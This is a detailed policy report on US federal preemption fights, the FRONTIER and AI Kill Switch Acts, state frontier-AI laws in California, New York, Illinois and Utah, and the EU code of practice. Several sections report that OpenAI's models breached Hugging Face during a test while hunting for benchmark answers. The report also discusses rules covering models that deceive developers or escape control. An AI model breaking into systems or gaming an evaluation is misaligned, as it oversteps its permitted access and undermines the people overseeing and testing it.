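Congress could settle the questions that the Anthropic cases left open, but it has not yet passed a law on frontier models. Its main influence so far has come from rejecting a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation, which senators voted 99 to 1 to remove from President Trump's budget bill on 1 July 2025. The administration has since been looking for another way to override the states.

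### The freeze that senators refused

Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, pushed for the freeze. Budget bills can pass the Senate by a simple majority, but their provisions have to affect spending or revenue. The committee therefore tied its version to $500 million in new broadband grants, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reports that some Republicans thought their own states had valuable AI laws, and some disliked putting popular internet grants at risk. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed on a weaker version with Cruz, then backed out and joined Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, in sponsoring the amendment to delete the freeze.

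The 99 votes overstate the opposition. Cruz himself cast one of them, which suggests that many senators gave up on the moratorium only once it was going to fail. The vote on the rest of the bill better explains why the objectors won. It passed 51 to 50, with the vice president breaking the tie, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. If Republican leaders had lost one more senator over AI, the bill would have failed.

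Supporters later tried to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill, but that also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

### An executive order and a policy statement

In December 2025 President Trump pursued the same aim without Congress. In Executive Order 14365 he directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to withhold part of a $42.5 billion broadband programme from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue. By June 2026 the effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

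To override a state law, a president needs a federal statute that conflicts with it; an executive order alone is not enough. The White House hoped to use the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices. Its order gave the FTC 90 days to explain when that act displaces state laws that require developers to alter "truthful outputs". The agency published a proposed policy statement on 1 July, more than three months late.

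The FTC argues that customers expect a model to try to answer accurately. If a state makes the developer alter the answers to serve some other goal, and customers don't know, the developer is deceiving them. On this theory, obeying the state law would mean breaking federal law, so federal law overrides it. FTC (2026) used Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination as its example, but Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that Colorado has since revised that law.

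The argument is weak because it assumes that customers don't know the company is obeying the state. If the company told them, it would be hard to say that it had deceived anyone, and the conflict would largely disappear.

The FTC took comments until 31 July. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, published a joint comment asking the agency to withdraw the statement. The signatories argued that the FTC would be judging which AI answers are accurate enough, in violation of the First Amendment, and that the vague wording would help officials put improper pressure on developers. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, objected that the FTC had not shown how obeying a state law could deceive anyone and that it had no power to preempt state laws. Miller and Whitford (2026) reported in *US FTC proposal to preempt state AI laws raises First Amendment concerns* that even some supporters of preemption doubted the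 plan would work.

As with other guidance, the FTC didn't have to invite these comments and doesn't have to answer them. Whether it adopts the statement may not matter much, because only a court can decide that a federal law displaces a state law.

### A draft that changed after objections

The next attempt in Congress offered federal safety rules in exchange for preemption. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act and asked the public to comment. The draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models.

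Two technology trade groups backed the draft, while consumer groups and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, attacked the preemption, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). The leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft couldn't be a basis for "productive dialogue". Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. More than 200 state legislators, 98 of them Republicans, asked Congress to remove the preemption, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

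On 23 July the sponsors introduced the safety provisions separately as the FRONTIER Act, with preemption limited to three subjects. They probably narrowed it because of the objections, since legislators need votes even though they have no duty to answer comments. They also dropped the three-year limit, so the remaining preemption would be permanent. Splitting up the draft had a practical purpose too, because a single bill would have had to go through as many as eight House committees (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

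### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) puts developers in three tiers, and each tier includes the duties of the tiers below it. The money thresholds cover the previous 36 months.

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents |
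| Large frontier | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework, register with the Commerce Department and hire an outside auditor every year |
| Very large frontier | Also has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a licensed verification organisation for continuing assessment |

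The yearly auditor checks whether a company has followed its own safety framework, while the verification organisation has the harder job of judging whether the framework is good enough. It must decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

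The verifier would report at least every six months to the company and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The company would then have to publish the report with redactions, which federal or state officials could ask the under secretary to review. That is more than the White House Accord's audit commitment requires. But the government's copies would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, so a journalist couldn't sue for the redacted parts.

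**Incident reports.** A developer would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about an incident such as stolen weights, loss of control over a model, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. If someone's life were in imminent danger, the developer would have 24 hours to tell law enforcement. The public could also report incidents. From 2028, Congress would get a yearly summary without company names.

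**Rulemaking.** The under secretary would have to make every regulation under the act through notice and comment. Anyone could then object to the minimum requirements for a safety framework and expect an answer, which they can't do with export controls. But the main rules would be due within 180 days, and the agency might try to claim good cause for skipping the proposal to meet that deadline.

The under secretary could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them, so Congress would have to change the law to cover a small company that built a dangerous model with less computing power. The bill authorises no money for this work beyond the registration fees that large developers would pay. The June draft would have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year, according to LawAI, a legal research group.

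Section 9(b) would stop states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. States could still apply general laws, regulate how people use AI, protect children and set rules for what state governments buy. The sponsors say in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) that the clause is aimed at the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

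The clause itself is less clear. California's law took effect in January 2026, so the state could argue that it imposes no "new" obligations. The bill also does not delay section 9, so states would lose their powers as soon as it became law, but large developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks. During that year, California might be unable to enforce its own framework requirement.

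In return, state attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports and could sue developers under the federal act, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. If the Justice Department brought its own case over the same violations, the state's case would have to wait.

In November Trahan was reworking the bill so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would also add disclosures and audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and she was considering going ahead without him.

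### Who could halt a model?

Two other proposals would give the government a statutory way to stop a dangerous model. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. In October, Politico reported that Anthropic had been circulating its own bill.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's October draft |
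|---|---|---|---|
| Who can halt a model | The commerce secretary | The homeland security secretary, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence | A federal district judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Review inside the government | A hearing at the Commerce Department, with a decision within 30 days of the request | A petition to the same secretary within 48 hours, with an answer due in five days | Not needed, because officials can't halt a model themselves |
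| Review by a court | The district court in Washington, but only once an order is final | The D.C. Circuit, on a petition within 60 days | A judge decides before the halt |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could first issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. Until a final order replaced it, courts could hear only constitutional claims. The June order against Anthropic lasted 18 days, so it would have ended before a judge could consider whether it was arbitrary. Anthropic would still have been better off under the act, because Commerce would have had to state a preliminary basis for the order and the conditions for lifting it, send Congress a copy within three days, and prove its case at a hearing if Anthropic requested one in time. A final order would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding.

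The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) has fewer protections. An order under it has no expiry date, and a company's petition counts as refused if the secretary fails to answer it in time.

Anthropic's draft would protect developers most. It would let a judge suspend a model only for an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. In June the company had said that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law", so the draft is consistent with that position only if it counts as a strong law. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

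Safety advocates were angrier. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they said the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic promised to revise it. The company stands to gain from limits on a power that officials had just used against it. But asking a judge first needn't take long, because judges can issue temporary orders within hours, sometimes without hearing the other side. The advocates' objection is strongest where the danger is real but officials can't yet prove it, and the FRONTIER Act's provisional orders suit that case better.

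The FRONTIER Act would also bar federal officials, including the president, from taking "any action" to limit a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, except under the act. That might cover even an informal request, such as the one that led OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. But the ban applies only when officials act because of such a risk. Lutnick's June letter instead cited the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, and another secretary could do the same.

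### What the Hugging Face breach changed

The two House bills appeared in the same week that OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face during a test while searching for the answers to a benchmark. The sponsors had already written both bills by then. The printed text of the Kill Switch Act is dated 13 July, about a week before the disclosure, and the FRONTIER Act grew out of the draft released in June. These dates don't support the concern, relayed in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), that the Kill Switch Act was a "knee-jerk reaction" to the incident. The breach did give the sponsors a vivid example and a larger audience for their bills.

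The breach is a poor example of what the Kill Switch Act would cover. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* points out that a repeat probably wouldn't trigger the bill's emergency powers, because they exclude anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The FRONTIER Act has no such exception for loss of control, so OpenAI would have had to report the breach within 72 hours. Officials would have had a harder time justifying an order to halt the models, because they would have needed to show an imminent risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage.

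Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, raises a broader concern in Reason that companies would do only what the government required instead of competing to be safer. That is a serious risk with any checklist. The FRONTIER Act reduces it for the largest developers by asking verifiers to judge whether the safeguards are adequate, but this depends heavily on the verifiers. They would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless their wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury, so the main penalty for careless work would be losing their licence.

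In November, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. It plans to quickly assess the causes of AI incidents and advise Congress on how to respond. The breach has not yet led to a federal law.

### Should a federal law override the states?

A developer releases the same model in every state, so the strictest state can end up setting the rules for the whole country, including for people who can't vote there. Federal officials also have access to intelligence about weapons and foreign hackers that state regulators lack. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act say that a uniform standard would prevent a patchwork of laws (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

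Supporters of preemption often point to the number of state laws. When the Senate rejected the freeze, Reason counted nearly 100 in force and nearly 1,000 more pending. But those totals cover AI laws of every kind, and Cantwell was defending state laws on robocalls and deepfakes, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Frontier safety is covered mainly by three state laws. They are similar enough that the June draft could closely track all three, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* shows. A company that complies with one probably already does much of what the others require.

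The states' best argument is that they acted while Congress didn't. If Congress overrides their laws and the federal rules turn out to be weak or out of date, states can't fill the gap, and Congress may take years to fix it. A future administration might also decline to enforce the federal rules, as BIS did with the Diffusion Rule. The FRONTIER Act would partly address both problems by requiring the under secretary to review the framework requirements every year and letting state attorneys general sue. But the attorneys general could enforce only the federal standard, even if it was weak.

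A federal floor would keep most of the benefits of a national law, including the halt power and the licensed verifiers, while letting states set stricter requirements. Developers would lose the certainty of a single set of rules, which would be a serious drawback if states made contradictory demands, such as one state requiring a disclosure that another forbids. So far the three laws seem to overlap much more than they conflict, which makes the floor look like the better option.

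### After the elections

House leaders sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced. In September Obernolte still hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December on a combined package. Eleven related bills, on subjects such as research and education, had cleared the House Science Committee by then, but none had reached the floor. In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune, Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were close to proposing their own bill in October, but disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to a Punchbowl report relayed in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill* (2026). Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January will have to start again.

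The next Congress will be very different because Democrats won at least 259 House seats and a 56-44 Senate majority in the November elections, as Lau and her co-authors report. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres, which few campaigns mentioned a few years ago, had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. But the question combined two issues, so a voter angry about a data centre driving up electricity bills would have given the same answer as one worried about dangerous models. An Annenberg Public Policy Center survey earlier in the year asked about regulation directly and found that 65 percent of Americans, including 53 percent of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

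Democrats still won't be able to pass an AI law on their own, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and the president can veto what passes. But they will be able to issue subpoenas, and Senator Ed Markey joked on election night that they would need to "plant new forests" for all the paper. Incoming chairs and other Democrats have promised inquiries into AI companies, surveillance and the White House's ties to the industry. Democrats and outside groups also want to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. It is less clear who will lead these inquiries, because some incoming chairs are lobbying against a special AI committee that would take cases away from them.

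Nvidia will be one of the first targets of investigation. Its board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive eleven days after he resigned, following direct lobbying by President Trump. Senator Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, has promised to investigate both the company's leadership and the administration.

The same scandal has caused the main AI fight over the year-end defence bill. Members of both parties want to use the bill to tighten limits on chip exports, and House leaders of both parties support adding some restrictions. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them. At the start of December, lawmakers were still circulating competing versions. If the remote-access ban became law, it would remove much of the doubt about whether BIS has power over rented chips.

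## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier models while Congress has debated a national one. All three require large developers to publish a plan for preventing catastrophes and to report serious incidents. These laws were modeled on SB 1047, a much tougher California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. A successor bill passed in California a year later, after legislators had weakened it several times. They left a good public record of what they changed, and sometimes of whom they were trying to satisfy.

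### SB 1047 and the veto

Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat, wrote SB 1047 for models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers to write a safety protocol before training began and to be able to shut the model down completely. It would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. An outside auditor would have checked their compliance every year.

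Wiener had already softened the bill in August 2024, two weeks before the final votes. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for one of the bill's sponsors, gives the reasons for many of the changes. Wiener dropped a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, because critics worried about the overhead. Developers would have to take "reasonable care", a familiar standard in injury lawsuits, instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. They would face civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. But they would have to publish their protocols and audit reports, with redactions, instead of sending them only to the state.

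Anthropic suggested some of these amendments, according to Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* (2024). The company then cautiously supported the bill but still disliked the state's power to set binding requirements for auditors, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024).

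Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill selected models. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model. He wanted a law based on evidence about what AI systems can do. But he accepted that California might have to act without Congress, and he called for "severe consequences for bad actors".

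### Sixty comments on a draft report

Newsom then asked three experts to recommend a better approach: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Their working group published a draft on 18 March 2025 with an online form for feedback. The group received more than 60 submissions, and academics, businesses and nonprofits each sent at least a quarter.

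The group apparently had no legal duty to answer criticisms of its draft, but it did. The final version of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), published on 17 June, summarised the criticisms and listed the changes the group had made. The group added a discussion of legal protection for whistleblowers who aren't employees. It also put more weight on starting with a narrow definition of a reportable incident, so that regulators wouldn't receive more reports than they could handle, and criticised more strongly any rule based on training computation alone. It kept its own view on many other points.

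This was a better response than commenters got from the Bureau of Industry and Security on the AI Diffusion Rule, but it doesn't show whose comments mattered. The group had promised not to attribute submissions, and its revisions also reflected its own further review and new developments in AI. Some commenters published what they sent, as four researchers did in *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report* (Arnold, Bullock and colleagues, 2025), but most of the exchange can't be reconstructed.

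The report did not endorse any bill. It recommended more transparency, outside assessment of companies' safety claims, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* notes that the report mostly mirrored the policies Newsom had vetoed, but did not seriously discuss legal liability.

### How SB 53 shrank

Wiener used the report to expand another of his bills, SB 53, which had passed the Senate 37-0 in May 2025. In July the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection strengthened the bill further by requiring yearly outside audits, starting in 2030 to give the new industry of AI auditors time to grow. The committee's reasons are in its *SB 53* (2025). By September the bill no longer included the audit requirement.

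| Duty or power | SB 1047, August 2024 | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a dangerous model | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban | No ban |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | Developer must disclose whether it can | Nothing |
| Safety plan | Publish and follow | Publish | Publish and follow, if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million |
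| Report on each new model | None for the public | Required | Required, but brief for smaller developers |
| Outside audit | Yearly from 2026 | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Risks from a company's own use of its models | Same ban as for release | Published assessments | Confidential summaries, normally every three months |
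| Protected whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and some advisers | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on safety risks |
| Changing which developers are covered | State agency, with a new board's approval | Attorney general | Legislature, on a state department's advice |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the computing cost of training, or 30 percent for a repeat | $10 million | $1 million per violation |

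In its September analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed 13 changes from the last round and explained that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The first change listed was dropping the audits. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations opposed it unless legislators amended it.

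The committee's list of concessions doesn't show which company asked for which change. According to Transformer, companies did most of their lobbying in Wiener's office instead of in public. In one request that did become public, OpenAI asked Newsom in August to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The enacted law has a much narrower provision, which lets the state accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule only if that rule is at least as strict as California's. The list doesn't mention this provision, so it's unclear whether OpenAI's request led to it.

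The changes from SB 1047 to SB 53 do not closely follow the objections in Newsom's veto message. He had objected to selecting models by size, yet SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and reserved its main duties for companies with large revenues. He had asked for severe consequences, yet the maximum penalty is now equal to 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company in the top tier. SB 53 dropped the release ban, the shutdown requirement and the oversight board, none of which he had singled out for criticism. It also dropped SB 1047's liability provisions. When Wiener announced his amendments, he stressed that there was "no liability", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

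This suggests that the burden on developers mattered more to the outcome than the governor's stated objection. The report may also have reassured him, since he had asked for evidence and the new bill was based on a study he had commissioned.

The comments on the draft report probably had some influence, but little of it remained after the summer. The final report raised the idea of protecting non-employees, the July bill covered contractors, and the September amendments removed that coverage. Legislators also limited most reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm. This was a concession to opponents, though the experts had initially recommended a narrow definition.

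Outsiders had about a week to study the final text of SB 53, dated 5 September. The Assembly passed it 59-7 on 12 September and the Senate agreed 29-8 the next day, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) still included the Chamber of Progress's objection to a $100 million threshold for computing costs, which was no longer in the bill. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill on 8 September. Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

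### New York's deal after the vote

New York legislators passed a stronger bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. The votes were 58-1 in the Senate and 119-22 in the Assembly, according to Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B*. The governor, Kathy Hochul, could still demand changes through a custom called a chapter amendment, in which the governor signs the bill as passed and legislative leaders promise to pass a second bill that alters it. No law obliges them to keep the promise, but they always have. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* (2025) reports that Hochul has used this method on roughly one in seven bills.

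Hochul opened the talks by proposing to replace the whole text with a near copy of SB 53. Legislators refused, and the talks stalled. They eventually strengthened her proposal, but the result was still a substantial rewrite of the bill, according to City & State (2025). She signed the act on 19 December.

The new version of New York's RAISE Act cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of what legislators had passed in June, so a first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million and later ones up to $3 million each. The June text applied to developers whose training costs passed $100 million, while the new one applies to those with more than $500 million in revenue, as Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* explains. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is much shorter than California's. A new office will receive the reports, according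 to the signing memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry, which conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger safeguards. The two sides bargained after the public votes, and neither had to publish its proposals or invite comments. California's committee analyses show much more of how that state's text changed.

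In January 2026 the New York Senate passed the bill amending the RAISE Act 58-1, the same margin as for the stronger version, so it is hard to tell from the votes what legislators wanted. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026) records that Governor Hochul signed the bill on 27 March. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and New York has already opened registration for large developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

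### Illinois brings back the audits

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to undergo yearly independent audits, a duty that California had dropped. It is the first state law to require such audits, which begin in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own safety plan, but nobody outside the company regularly checks that it does. A violation is likely to come to light only if an employee speaks up or something goes wrong. An auditor can examine records and controls before that happens. An audit's value depends on what the auditor can see and whether anyone outside the company can read the findings. SB 1047 would have given the auditor access to unredacted material and required the company to publish a redacted report and give the attorney general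 the full one on request.

Before SB 315, one of its lead sponsors, Representative Daniel Didech, had introduced another Illinois bill, which the California experts cited in June 2025 as an example of state proposals for safety plans and yearly audits.

The industry's position had also shifted. In 2025 California legislators dropped an audit requirement to placate opponents. On 2 June 2026, a month before the governor of Illinois signed SB 315, OpenAI proposed that Congress require every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year. Its blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), praised SB 315. Support from a leading developer probably helped the bill pass by making it harder for opponents to argue that audits were unworkable, although OpenAI also wanted a federal law that would replace SB 315.

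Even so, the delay was long. Under SB 1047, the first audits would have been due in 2026.

### The White House stops a bill in Utah

In Republican-led Utah, Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican who had worked in sales at Google, wrote HB 286. The bill used the same threshold of 10^26 operations as California's law and placed its heaviest duties on companies with at least $500 million in revenue. These companies would have had to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days. Those with popular chatbots that children might use would also have needed a child protection plan. The bill would have given whistleblowers a right to sue.

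A House committee approved the bill without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to the Senate majority leader, Kirk Cullimore, that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

The president cannot legally veto a state bill, but the letter could still influence Cullimore and his colleagues. They belong to the president's party, and the president's December 2025 order had threatened broadband funding for states with strict AI laws. The Senate might have dropped the bill anyway, but the sequence of events makes the letter the most likely explanation.

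Opponents in California bargained over particular clauses, and legislators could show what they had conceded, but if a bill is called "unfixable", its author has nothing to negotiate. Most of the cases so far concern outsiders trying to check the executive branch. In Utah, the federal executive checked a state legislature, and the people who had supported the bill in committee had no way to respond.

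In June, Fiefia won a Republican primary against a sitting state senator, Dan McCay, with 69.5 percent of the vote. The result suggests that the White House's opposition did him little harm, but it doesn't prove voters wanted his AI bill, since he was also known for a law on data rights.

### What California's law has revealed so far

The public can read only some of the documents produced under SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. Developers' safety plans and reports on new models are public. Incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) exempts them from the public records law, along with whistleblower reports and companies' assessments of the risks from their own use of their models. The first yearly summary of incidents, without company names, is due from 1 January 2027. Until then, outsiders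 can't use a records request to find out whether developers have reported any incidents.

The published plans are useful mainly because they are now enforceable. Most large developers published something similar before the law, as Transformer pointed out. California can fine a company that breaks its own plan or makes a materially misleading statement about it. But the law sets no minimum standard for the plan's content, so a company can comply by promising little and takes on more legal risk if it promises more. Developers may respond by writing vaguer plans, which comparing the plans over several years could reveal.

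The definition of an incident may also leave out events that the public would expect to hear about. The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 probably didn't meet California's main tests. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls counts only if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. The July 2025 version of SB 53 also counted loss of control that damaged property, which would have fitted the breach much better, but legislators removed those words in the September round of concessions.

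### Do states test laws for Congress?

In its blueprint, OpenAI calls its plan for a national law "reverse federalism". Under this plan, states develop and refine a common approach, Congress adopts it for the whole country, and the federal law then overrides state laws on the same risks.

California Governor Gavin Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York Governor Kathy Hochul treated it as one. The FRONTIER Act in Congress has nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's law, the same reporting deadline as New York's and yearly audits like those in Illinois. Federal legislators can evidently learn from state laws without copying the weakest version.

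The state laws are still largely untested. California hasn't published its first summary of incidents, New York's law isn't in force, and no Illinois audit has begun. If Congress overrode these laws now, it would end them before anyone had seen their results. It would also be treating the terms of a political bargain as findings. California's 15-day deadline and $1 million penalty came out of negotiations in Sacramento, and there is no evidence yet that they work.

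Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, suspected in 2025 that OpenAI's real aim was to reduce the number of bills, Transformer reported. OpenAI's blueprint gives some reason to doubt that, because it calls for audits and for mandatory federal testing of the most capable models before release, both of which go beyond California's law. But OpenAI also wants to get rid of the state laws, and a weaker federal bill could do that without requiring audits or testing.

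Others complain that separate state laws create a costly patchwork. Anthropic raised this concern mildly when it endorsed SB 53, and Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, welcomed New York's changes because they brought the law closer to California's. For frontier safety, the cost looks small so far. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours will meet both California's and New York's usual deadlines, and the companies with the heaviest duties earn more than half a billion dollars a year. The complaint would be stronger if many more states added their own requirements, as Utah nearly did with its child protection plans.

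California's clause on equivalent federal rules could limit that cost without preemption. A developer could satisfy the state's reporting rules by filing one federal incident report. The clause covers only incident reports, but states could write similar ones for safety plans and audits.

The best reason for Congress not to wait for the states' results is that AI is moving faster than legislatures. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, published in September 2026 after reports of AI agents hacking companies, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. They still wanted new laws, but they also asked the leading laboratories to agree among themselves on a pace of development that outsiders could verify. The speed of AI development is a good argument for passing a federal law soon, but a federal floor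 would address that concern as well as full preemption would.

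## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union published three drafts of its code of practice for general-purpose AI and took comments on each before the final text appeared in July 2025. California's experts took comments on one draft of their report, and none of the US executive branch's decisions on frontier models went through as many public drafts as the EU code did. The code is voluntary, but it tells developers how to meet binding legal duties.

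### What the AI Act leaves to the code

The AI Act, which took effect in August 2024, puts four extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce its systemic risks; report serious incidents "without undue delay"; and keep the model secure. The Act doesn't specify which tests are good enough or how long a delay is undue. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), an academic paper, attributes this vagueness to legislators adding general-purpose AI late in the negotiations.

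Article 56 of the Act requires the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, to have the missing detail written into a code. The code is meant to serve until formal European standards exist.

A company that signs the code can show that it complies with the Act by following the code. This involves less paperwork and gives more legal certainty than proving compliance some other way, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is adequate for this purpose. However, following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* (2025). A company that refuses to sign has the same legal duties and must find its own way to prove that it meets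 them. The White House Accord has no such law behind it, so a company that doesn't join has no corresponding legal duties.

### A thousand participants and three drafts

On 30 July 2024 the AI Office opened a consultation and invited people to take part in drafting the code. The consultation drew 427 submissions, and nearly 1,000 people attended the first online meeting on 30 September. The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead four working groups and write the text. They included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Rishi Bommasani, who also worked on the California report.

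| Version | Time for comments | Systemic risks every signatory must assess | Outside assessment before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, 14 November 2024 | Two weeks | Six | "Sufficient" independent testing of models with systemic risk |
| Second draft, 19 December 2024 | Four weeks | Five | Only if the model may add new risk or the company lacks expertise |
| Third draft, 11 March 2025 | Under three weeks | Four | Harder to opt out |
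| Final text, 10 July 2025 | None | Four, plus any others the company identifies | Required, with two exceptions |

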